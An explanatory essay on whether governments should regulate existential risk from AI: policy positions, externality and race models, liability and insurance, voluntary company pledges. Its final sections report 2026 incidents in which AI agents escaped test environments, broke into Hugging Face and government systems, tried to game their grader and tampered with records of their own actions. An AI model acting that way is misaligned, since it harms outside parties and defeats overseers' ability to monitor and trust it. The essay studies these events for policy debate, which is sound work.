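# Should governments lead on existential risk from AI, or stay out of the way?

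## The question and the range of positions

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically damage humanity's prospects. The definition includes outcomes that people would survive, such as a lasting loss of control to AI systems, or a tyranny that AI makes too stable to overthrow. Many researchers, company heads and politicians now take the risk seriously, but they disagree sharply about what governments should do. Some think only governments can contain the danger. Others expect governments to do more harm than good, and want them mainly to avoid obstructing the developers and safety researchers who understand the systems. Most people in the debate hold positions in between.

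Discussion centers on two routes to disaster. One is misuse, in which people use an AI system for a destructive end, as when a terrorist group gets a model's help in making a pathogen. The other is loss of control, in which a system pursues something its makers never intended and nobody manages to stop it. Loss of control starts from a failure of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A minor case occurred in mid-2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents got out of an isolated test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei thinks a more capable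 and equally misaligned group of agents could have done catastrophic damage.

Some harms don't fit neatly into either route. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 lists systemic risks, such as threats to human autonomy, alongside malicious use and malfunction. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh likewise distinguishes a sudden, decisive catastrophe from smaller disruptions that accumulate and weaken a society until it fails.

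Most fears of extinction concern superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built it. One way to build it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with less and less human direction. Amodei thinks this has begun across the industry. Estimates of the danger vary widely. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a machine will have no desire to preserve itself unless somebody programs one in. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the risk from existing models low but put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent.

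Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies and other organizations, called developers, train these models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and several in China. Because the frontier keeps moving, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability and sets no fixed threshold of computing power. Proposed statutes, however, tend to use the amount of computing that went into a model, because a company must be able to tell whether a law applies to it.

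Private companies do this work largely because it is so expensive. For more than a decade, the abilities of AI models have risen predictably with the computing power behind them, and the computing power now required costs billions of dollars. Investors supply the money because they expect customers. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic approached its stock-market listing with talk of a $30 trillion market; Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that AI could pose existential risks to humanity. By contrast, governments built the first nuclear weapons with public money and in military secrecy. No government is publicly known to have trained a frontier model, so firms have the machines and the expertise, and they make the daily decisions about safety.

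Supporters of state action point to an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who make the decision. Shareholders collect the revenue from a risky model, while everyone bears the risk of disaster. Opponents point to government failure, in which a state measure makes matters worse because of poor information, bad incentives or rigid procedure. They also warn of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms that lawmakers wanted to restrain.

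### From non-interference to a state-run project

Government leadership means that the state sets the goals and limits for managing existential risk and can compel developers to comply. A state that announces goals companies may ignore is not leading, nor is one that makes companies file reports but puts no limit on what they build. Non-interference means that the state leaves decisions about the risk to developers and researchers and avoids measures that hinder them. Neither term implies a view on how fast AI should advance. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that governance can change the direction of development as well as slow it, and a developer left alone may choose to go slowly.

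The most hands-off position is that the state should take no AI-specific measures and that AI companies should be subject to the same laws of fraud, contract and negligence as any other company. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen defended roughly this view in 2023, arguing that companies should be free to build AI as fast as they can. The Trump administration has come close to it at times. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with the president in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Basu's (2026) summary in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the terms were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

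The next position gives the state an enabling role, in which it funds research, builds expertise and shares information but compels no one. Britain adopted this role in 2023 when it founded a public institute to test models that companies share voluntarily. A 2025 Brookings essay, *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?*, argues for a more limited version, in which policymakers spend most of their energy on more urgent harms but still make sure they understand the existential threat.

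Disclosure laws require developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents, but they forbid nothing. Anthropic held this position through 2025, when it backed such laws in California and New York. Its reasoning, which Amodei sets out in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law written then might well have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would give legislators the evidence to write a better law later.

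With mandatory outside audits, the public doesn't have to take the developer's word. The most intrusive kind of auditor is an embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor who has employee-like access inside a developer, much as some bank supervisors work among a bank's staff. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) also favors compulsory oversight in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead*, arguing that the June 2026 executive order on AI created the framework for a workable regime but failed to make it mandatory. Even a compulsory audit can leave the final decision to the company if a bad result has no consequences.

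Licensing removes that final say, because a model may not be trained or released without official permission. A power to block is slightly weaker, since a developer can release a model unless officials object, whereas a license requires it to wait for their approval. The difference matters most when the agency is slow or short of staff. By June 2026 Amodei had moved to this step, using the US Federal Aviation Administration as a template. Qualified third parties would test large models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that presented unacceptable risk, but only for those four dangers. Amodei also asked for safeguards against political favoritism.

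A state-imposed limit or halt restricts how capable AI may become, or how quickly, regardless of any single model's merits. The milder form, pacing, slows the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Others want a stop. In October 2025, hundreds of public figures signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, has asked for an indefinite pause. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, takes the more cautious position that governments need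 not restrain AI yet, but should act soon to keep the ability to do so, because the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model could each take it away.

The last position is a state-run project, in which the government builds frontier AI itself or takes over the companies that do. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, though its purpose was to win a race, not to reduce existential risk. Under what is called soft nationalization, the companies stay private, but the government can get much of the same control through contracts, security rules, equity stakes or pressure.

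Under these definitions, non-interference covers the first two steps, and leadership begins at licensing. Disclosure duties and audits lie in the middle, where the state imposes requirements but the developer still decides what to build and release. The scale measures who makes the decisions about risk, not the total amount of government, and a country can be at two places on it at once. For example, a ministry of defense may spend heavily on military AI while the legislature leaves private developers unregulated.

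### How large, how competent, how entitled

The size of the risk does not by itself settle how much governments should do. A grave risk justifies state control only if state action would reduce the risk and the state has the right to act, and either condition can fail even when the risk is grave. Similarly, dismissing the danger as science fiction is not enough to show that the state should keep out.

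Someone could accept Hubinger's figure but deny that states are competent. On this view, politicians answer to one country's voters within one term of office, whereas most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm live abroad or in the future. The same politicians also want AI for their armies. If this is right, a higher estimate of the risk strengthens the case against state control, because a bungled intervention would do more harm. Anthropic held a milder, related view before 2026. It thought the danger could be enormous but opposed detailed rules because it believed legislators could not yet write good ones.

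The reverse combination, support for regulation without much concern about extinction, is just as common. Supporters of the European Union's AI Act suggested that discrimination was a greater threat than extinction, according to CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*. The parliament still passed a bill that banned some uses of AI, such as the social scoring of citizens, and put others under official supervision. A September 2026 article in TheWrap treated the debate over whether AI "will kill us all" as less relevant than why oversight was taking so long. People who argue this way would have little reason to change their minds about regulation even if they learned that the chance of extinction was zero.

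Discussions most often leave out the question of who is entitled to lead. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, and even more to letting the head of the leading company set the pace. That objection would hold even if Anthropic were proven to know more about the risk than anyone else. A similar objection applies to governments. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, judges that the order of June 2026 rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking. Someone could consider the officials who run such a scheme fully competent and still deny that a president may set it up without the legislature.

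### Hard cases

Several real policies are difficult to place on the scale, and they show where the definitions need care.

Public grants for alignment research are the easiest case. A strict believer in the first step must reject them because they are specific to AI, but they take no decisions away from developers and hinder nobody, so they belong to the enabling role and are compatible with non-interference. Conditions can change this. If a ministry pays for a developer's computing on the condition that officials approve its training plans, and the developer comes to depend on the money, the payment has the same effect as a command.

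Voluntary testing is harder to classify, because a company may not dare to refuse it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, describes a new voluntary US framework for frontier models, whose rulebook the government kept private after a White House meeting in August 2026 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. The word "voluntary" suggests an enabling role, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes the framework as licensing in practice. The testing is voluntary if a company that declines loses only goodwill, but if officials can respond by withholding export permits or public contracts, the company is under a licensing rule that no legislature has passed. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is the case while the text stays secret, and Conner notes that even the range of models it covers is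 an open question. That is one reason to take seriously ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), in which advocacy groups asked the president to publish the text.

Federal preemption would bar US states from making their own AI laws. Whether this counts as non-interference depends on what Congress enacts in their place. If Congress enacts nothing, developers escape duties that California or New York would have imposed, and the federal action leaves AI less regulated. If Congress passes a strict safety statute at the same time, preemption gives one national authority the lead. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the policy framework that accompanied Amodei's June essay, opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposal, and would in any case leave the states free to legislate on matters such as child safety.

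Ordinary liability in the courts belongs near the non-interference end. A judge who orders a developer to compensate its victims is using state power, and the prospect of such orders changes how developers behave. But the judge applies rules that bind every business and sets no policy for AI, so someone who rejects all AI-specific law can consistently favor lawsuits. Liability is an incomplete defense against existential risk, because nobody can sue after an extinction, and the damages from a disaster far short of that would exceed any company's assets. Insurance might partly make up for this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers it as a market-based way to regulate frontier AI that could draw on markets' ability to experiment and gather information. If a statute made insurance compulsory, though, a developer that no insurer would cover could not operate, so insurers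 would in effect be licensing developers.

Non-interference, as defined here, protects both developers and safety researchers, whose interests can conflict. An outside researcher who wants to test a model needs permission from the developer, who can refuse or restrict what the researcher publishes. A law that forces companies to admit evaluators interferes with the developer but removes an obstacle for the researcher. The September accord left this choice to the firms, which remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight, as Wheeler (2026) complains in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*. Anyone who wants the state to stay out of the way therefore has to specify whose way they mean. Sometimes the two interests coincide. Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about how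 powerful AI goes wrong. If so, a halt at the wrong moment delays safety researchers along with everyone else.

### From private worry to public policy

Early writers on the danger from AI seldom looked to governments. The mathematician I. J. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky both worried that a superintelligence could seize control, but neither called for action. The small community that took up the subject in the 2000s worked mainly on technical research, and many in it feared that officials would misunderstand the problem or turn it into an arms race. A prominent open letter in 2015 encouraged more research. The turn toward regulation came in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter asking developers to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if developers did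 not. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no pause followed. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of experts in signing the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The United States reversed course in 2025, when President Trump returned to office and revoked the previous administration's order on AI safety. Brookings observed that policymakers moved away from existential risk at that year's international summit in Paris. In February 2026, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) advertised the rejection of global governance. Calls for regulation soon returned, this time with developers among the most vocal supporters. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes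 one week in June 2026 when the president issued the new executive order, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, and two members of Congress were circulating a bipartisan draft bill. Amodei's appeal for pacing followed in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably. By November, Amodei was proposing legislation that would embed evaluators in the companies and legally limit how fast the companies could move.

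## Why developers might not manage the risk on their own

The main argument for government leadership does not depend on developers being ignorant or malicious. Even a decent, well-informed company, the argument goes, will take more risk than the public should accept, because of how it earns its money and whom it competes with. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer bears only a small part of the cost of a catastrophe.
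2. A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.
3. Only a state can bind every developer in its territory.
4. So the state must set the limits.

Critics have a serious reply to each premise. They argue that lawsuits might make developers pay for the harm they risk, that a good reputation might be worth more than a head start, and that no government can bind a developer in another country.

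### Harm to everyone else

An example with invented numbers shows how the externality works. Suppose that delaying a model by a month costs a firm $5 billion and cuts the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points. In a disaster, the firm would lose $1 trillion, which is all it has, and everyone else would lose $100 trillion. The delay is worth a thousandth of $1 trillion to the firm, or $1 billion, which is less than it costs, so the firm does not delay. For society as a whole, the firm included, the delay is worth a thousandth of $101 trillion, or $101 billion. After subtracting the $5 billion cost, society misses out on a net benefit of $96 billion.

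The firm in this example does care about disaster, and would accept a month's delay if it cut the risk by more than 0.5 percentage points. But society would gain from the delay even if it cut the risk by only 0.005 percentage points. If a month-long precaution would cut the risk by an amount between those two figures, society would benefit from it, but the firm has no financial reason to take it.

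In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that AI companies are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause. As a sign of the effect on safety research, Kolt notes that only about two percent of papers at the leading AI conference dealt with safety. That figure is several years old and counts papers, not money or effort.

Money is a poor measure of loss when the loss is extinction. Economists usually price a risk of death by looking at what people accept in return for small risks, such as extra pay for dangerous work, but there may be no sum for which people would accept certain death for themselves and their children. Extinction would also leave nobody to rebuild. The $100 trillion figure excludes the people who would otherwise have been born later, and philosophers disagree about how much they should count. For all these reasons, the true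 loss is larger than the figure. Kolt recommends that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes, which is one way to allow for what the figure omits.

Executives and their families would also die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, so they have a reason for caution that does not show up in the company's accounts. This may not change their decisions much, because an executive who expects a less careful rival to build the same system anyway can conclude that holding back would save nobody.

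### Making developers pay

The standard remedy for an externality is to charge the firm for the harm. If a court could make the firm in the example pay for everyone's losses, the month's delay would be worth $101 billion to it, and it would delay without any official telling it to. Liability also leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know the system best.

But liability works best for accidents that a company would survive. It deters a company less when the damages would exceed its assets, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. The firm in the example would already lose its entire $1 trillion in a disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit for another $100 trillion gives it no new reason to be careful.

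Some scholars want courts to act before a fatal accident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a dispute over punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. The law professor Gabriel Weil would expand them, so that a developer responsible for a near miss pays for the risk of catastrophe it created. Suppose an AI system escapes and does little damage, but the court finds that there was a one in 10,000 chance of a $100 trillion loss. A charge of $10 billion would reflect that risk, and a large firm could pay it. Other scholars would limit or bar punitive damages. Weil's method also works only if somebody notices the near miss and the court can estimate a probability on which experts differ enormously.

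It can also be hard to tell who is responsible. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) looks to other industries for lessons and treats healthcare as a warning, because it is unclear who should answer for the result when a doctor acts on a machine's advice. The paper finds a more useful model in cybersecurity, where developers have a continuing duty to monitor and repair their products.

Compulsory insurance is another way to address the problem of limited assets. A firm pays part of the expected loss each year through its premiums, and the insurer has a reason to inspect the firm, demand precautions and refuse cover if it is careless. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurer, estimates that commercial insurers can cover a single company for about $20 billion at most. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points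 would then save the insurer only an expected $20 million, and a discount of that size would not persuade a firm to accept a $5 billion delay. Insurance would therefore have to reduce the risk mainly through the conditions insurers attach to it.

Trout therefore favors mandating insurance only for catastrophes, through a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures. Trout's model is the American nuclear power industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners realized that one careless operator could ruin them all. They set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and an industry mutual now insures only the institute's members and uses the inspections to set premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation.

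Nuclear plants had liability insurance before the Three Mile Island accident, and a 1975 law required every operator to contribute if one plant's losses exceeded its cover. These measures were not enough to make the owners police each other until after the accident. Federal officials could also revoke a plant's license both before and after it. If AI developers likewise reformed only after their first disaster, and that disaster caused extinction, the reform would come too late. Trout accepts that nobody can insure against extinction, but hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes will also make the largest ones less likely.

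Liability and insurance both weaken further if a company expects the state to rescue it, a problem economists call charity hazard. It arises when a disaster is big enough to force the government to respond and the industry seems too important to let fail. Trout thinks frontier AI increasingly meets both conditions. Even without a bailout, emergency services, relief for victims and favorable contracts would all move costs from the developer to the taxpayer. The evidence from other industries is mixed, however. Trout found little sign of such help after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and points out that a disaster might bring a crackdown instead of a rescue.

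Both remedies rely on state power, but they are alternatives to official limits on what developers may build. If they worked, the state could charge developers for the danger they create and let them set their own limits.

Trout expected developers' limited assets to be the main problem, but the race for market share came to seem more important. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk would behave much differently if either had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover an accident.

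### Slowing down alone

Economists often describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. In the table below, two firms choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers, again invented, are each firm's expected profit in billions of dollars after allowing for the chance of disaster, with Firm A's profit first.

| | Firm B slows down | Firm B races |
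|---|---|---|
| **Firm A slows down** | 30, 30 | 5, 40 |
| **Firm A races** | 40, 5 | 10, 10 |

If firm B slows down, firm A earns 40 by racing and 30 by slowing down. If B races, A earns 10 by racing and 5 by slowing down. A therefore earns more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and earn 10, though each would earn 30 if both slowed down. These payoffs exclude harm to outsiders, so even firms that cared only about profit would want a rule that made both slow down.

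*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

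Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But with *n* equal teams it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made disaster more likely by *ε*, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at

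*s* = *μ* / (*en*).

If *μ* is at least *en*, where *e* is the teams' enmity and *n* is the number of teams, they choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). With *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, it is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If the five teams have an enmity of 0.5, it falls to 60 percent. A higher *μ* makes the race safer because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

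Information about capability makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when teams know no one's capability, including their own. It rises to 67 percent when every team knows every team's capability, because the leader must then take risks unless it is well ahead. It is also 67 percent when teams know only their own capability, because weak teams gamble. More teams generally mean more danger, but in this last case extra teams make the race safer if skill matters enough, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

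In this simplified model, teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other later, and only the first AI matters. Still, it shows that competition can be dangerous even without any externality toward the public, since the teams count a disaster as a total loss and risk it anyway. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. But mergers would reduce commercial competition, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) defends as a check on the concentration of power, while also calling for limits on superintelligence.

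*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a newer model that estimates how much competition between developers adds to the risk. It follows three companies from the point at which AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they instead followed a common rule that served only their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 percent. The outcomes differ because racing companies compete for a commercial prize and each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. By Gan's averaged estimate, competition for the prize explains 65 percent of the gap in risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, it explains 44 percent.

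Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at that speed, so neither figure is a finding. The split between the two forces is more useful than the totals, because it suggests that much of the pressure to race would remain even if developers had to pay for the damage they risk.

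*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little experimental evidence too. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. How people play a game is weak evidence of how companies behave, but the result fits Trout's observation that startups dependent on investors' money worry more about falling behind than about a remote catastrophe.

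### Restraint without a government

Competition need not lead to a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, there is a growing chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms race if the danger is low, but pace themselves without any law if it is high enough that racing is in neither firm's interest. At intermediate levels of danger, both outcomes are stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

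Small changes to the payoff table produce the middle case. If the payoff for racing against a slower rival is 25 instead of 40, because the racer risks its own future, then each firm prefers to slow down as long as the other does. A government might then only need to bring the firms together and help them trust each other, which is part of the enabling role.

The firms in the model weigh the danger against their own profits, so they may still race when the public would find the risk intolerable. The model also assumes that firms agree on how large the danger is, but real developers disagree. Trout describes a related problem, the unilateralist's curse, which affects even firms that want only the public good. If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them will.

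Secrecy also makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms gain more from cheating when they can hide their progress, because they can build up a lead before a rival reacts. In the 2013 model, by contrast, knowledge of rivals increases the danger because teams choose only once. They can use what they know to decide whether to gamble, but not to respond to a rival's cheating. Real developers make new decisions every month, which favors openness.

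Companies sometimes slow down on their own. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), Alex Heath reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, and Anthropic delayed a training run that autumn. Such cases show that some restraint is possible under competition, but not that a company would hold back for long while its rivals kept going.

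Amodei has a more ambitious theory of how a company can improve its competitors, which he calls the race to the top. A careful developer publishes safety techniques that others can copy, and its responsible practices attract talented people. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

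Competition can plausibly push developers toward safety, and this is not unique to Anthropic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cautions against assuming that competition always reduces safety, since reliability has its own benefits. But competition works best on improvements that recruits or customers can see. A firm wins business when its chatbot invents fewer facts, but they can't see that it has made a rare catastrophe slightly less likely. Trout argued that developers neglected the rare cases, citing 2025 reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, some run only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling superhuman AI.

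Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Karpf criticizes Anthropic for warning about the race while winning it. By the logic of the 2013 model, founding a careful company also adds a team to the race. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, but his evidence is mostly his own account of hiring, and nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without the company. He also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and no longer expects setting an example to be enough to stop it. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that universal compliance requires a law.

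### Binding everyone

Developers could in principle sign a binding contract to slow down, but such an agreement among competitors may break antitrust law. This is partly why Amodei says that some forms of coordination need government support. A government could provide that support by permitting the agreement without forcing anyone to join. The agreement would still not cover firms that refused to sign or were founded later. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the cautious pace alone, its rivals slow down only partway, and the risk falls much less than it would under a rule that applied to every company.

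Gan finds that companies would slow down, even without a limit on speed, if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and what they publish also helps foreign competitors.

Developers' support for a common rule does not prove that the rule would be good for the public. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposals regulatory capture, because large companies can absorb costs that startups cannot. In the payoff table, developers could want a rule for both safety and profit, since a rule that makes the race safer also makes the firms in it richer.

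Foreign developers are a harder problem, because the third premise covers only a state's own territory and existential risk crosses borders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but says this is difficult to do internationally. Critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already argue that domestic rules would give foreign competitors an advantage.

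Under the 2013 formula, a national rule could reduce the risk or increase it. With five teams, an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If a government makes three of the teams act as one, three competitors remain and the chance falls to 33 percent. But if the race then becomes one between hostile nations and enmity rises to 1, the chance is 67 percent, which is higher than before the government intervened.

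A national limit can still help. A country whose developers are a year ahead can slow them for some months before foreign developers catch up, and safety researchers can use that time. Once the lead is gone, slowing down further at home does little unless foreign governments restrain their own developers too. Amodei's plan therefore ends with trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, whose compliance he expects to be hard to verify.

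## How voluntary self-policing by AI companies has worked

In theory, competition pushes AI developers to take too little care. Their conduct since 2023 is an imperfect test of this, because California and the European Union had imposed some duties on them by 2026. But for most of that period, the companies decided for themselves what to test, when to stop and whom to tell.

### Promises and revisions

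In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release, involve outside experts and protect the models from theft. There was no penalty for breaking these promises. That September, developers began to publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities a company will test for and the precautions it will take if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, records that sixteen companies agreed to publish such a framework at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more joined later, and METR counted twelve published frameworks.

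The most demanding promise in these documents was to pause, as Anthropic's first framework committed the company to do if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. A company that keeps such a pledge slows down even if its rivals don't, which the theory of the race predicts companies won't do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided their pledges to pause alone, some of them by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

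The institute organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it is hardly neutral, but Anthropic's own policy of February 2026 supports its account. Savine's *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects* quotes a passage in which the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. That may well be right, but a pledge to pause only if rivals do too gives no protection in a race, which is when the public needs it most.

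Companies have also broken smaller promises. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to company policies, finds that companies tend to break commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Because the group looks for violations, its list doesn't show how often companies keep their promises.

The Future of Life Institute also graded nine developers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on plans for existential safety, and six failed in that category. Those grades are low partly because nobody has a proven method of controlling superintelligence.

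Companies sometimes keep restrictions on their models despite serious consequences. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), the Defense Department stopped using the models and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but the episode shows how quickly a competitor can step in when a company refuses. In this case, though, the pressure to give way came from a government as well as from the market.

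### The incidents of 2026

In the summer and fall of 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI agents had acted on real outside systems during tests or internal use. These incidents are better evidence of how self-policing works than any framework, because they show whether a company notices when its own model misbehaves.

In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team saw warning signs in late May, when agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not grasp the significance of this. They had the immediate fault repaired, testing resumed, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

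OpenAI was slow to discover its agents' attack on Hugging Face but quick to disclose it. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity on its network prompted OpenAI to investigate. It traced the attack to its agents on July 20 and told the public on July 21.

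OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behavior, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts. METR and Redwood identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and some 700 of these agents went on to join the attack. They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked, so that they could trick it. OpenAI's first statement (2026) had described models fixated on finding the answers to a test, but METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. The agents also tampered with records of their own actions. These findings are more worrying than OpenAI's first account, because developers rely on such records to find out what their models have done.

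However, OpenAI limited the outside reviewers to the events of July 7 to 13, which left out the missed warnings in May. Most of what is known about those warnings comes from the company.

Afterwards, OpenAI locked away the model that led the attack, delayed some training runs, isolated its test environments more strictly and spent more computing power on monitoring its agents' reasoning. These changes were substantial but did not end the problem. Görgen (2026) notes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI admitted to another intrusion on September 20, weeks after announcing new safeguards.

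Görgen's commentary, which is sharply critical of the companies, also describes two cases in which OpenAI did worse than it had with Hugging Face. In one, its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI missed this, and researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered it. In the other, an agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but told the Australian government only on September 10, through a public mailbox. Days later, OpenAI published its own protocol for reporting incidents, along with a list of incidents that left out the Medicare case.

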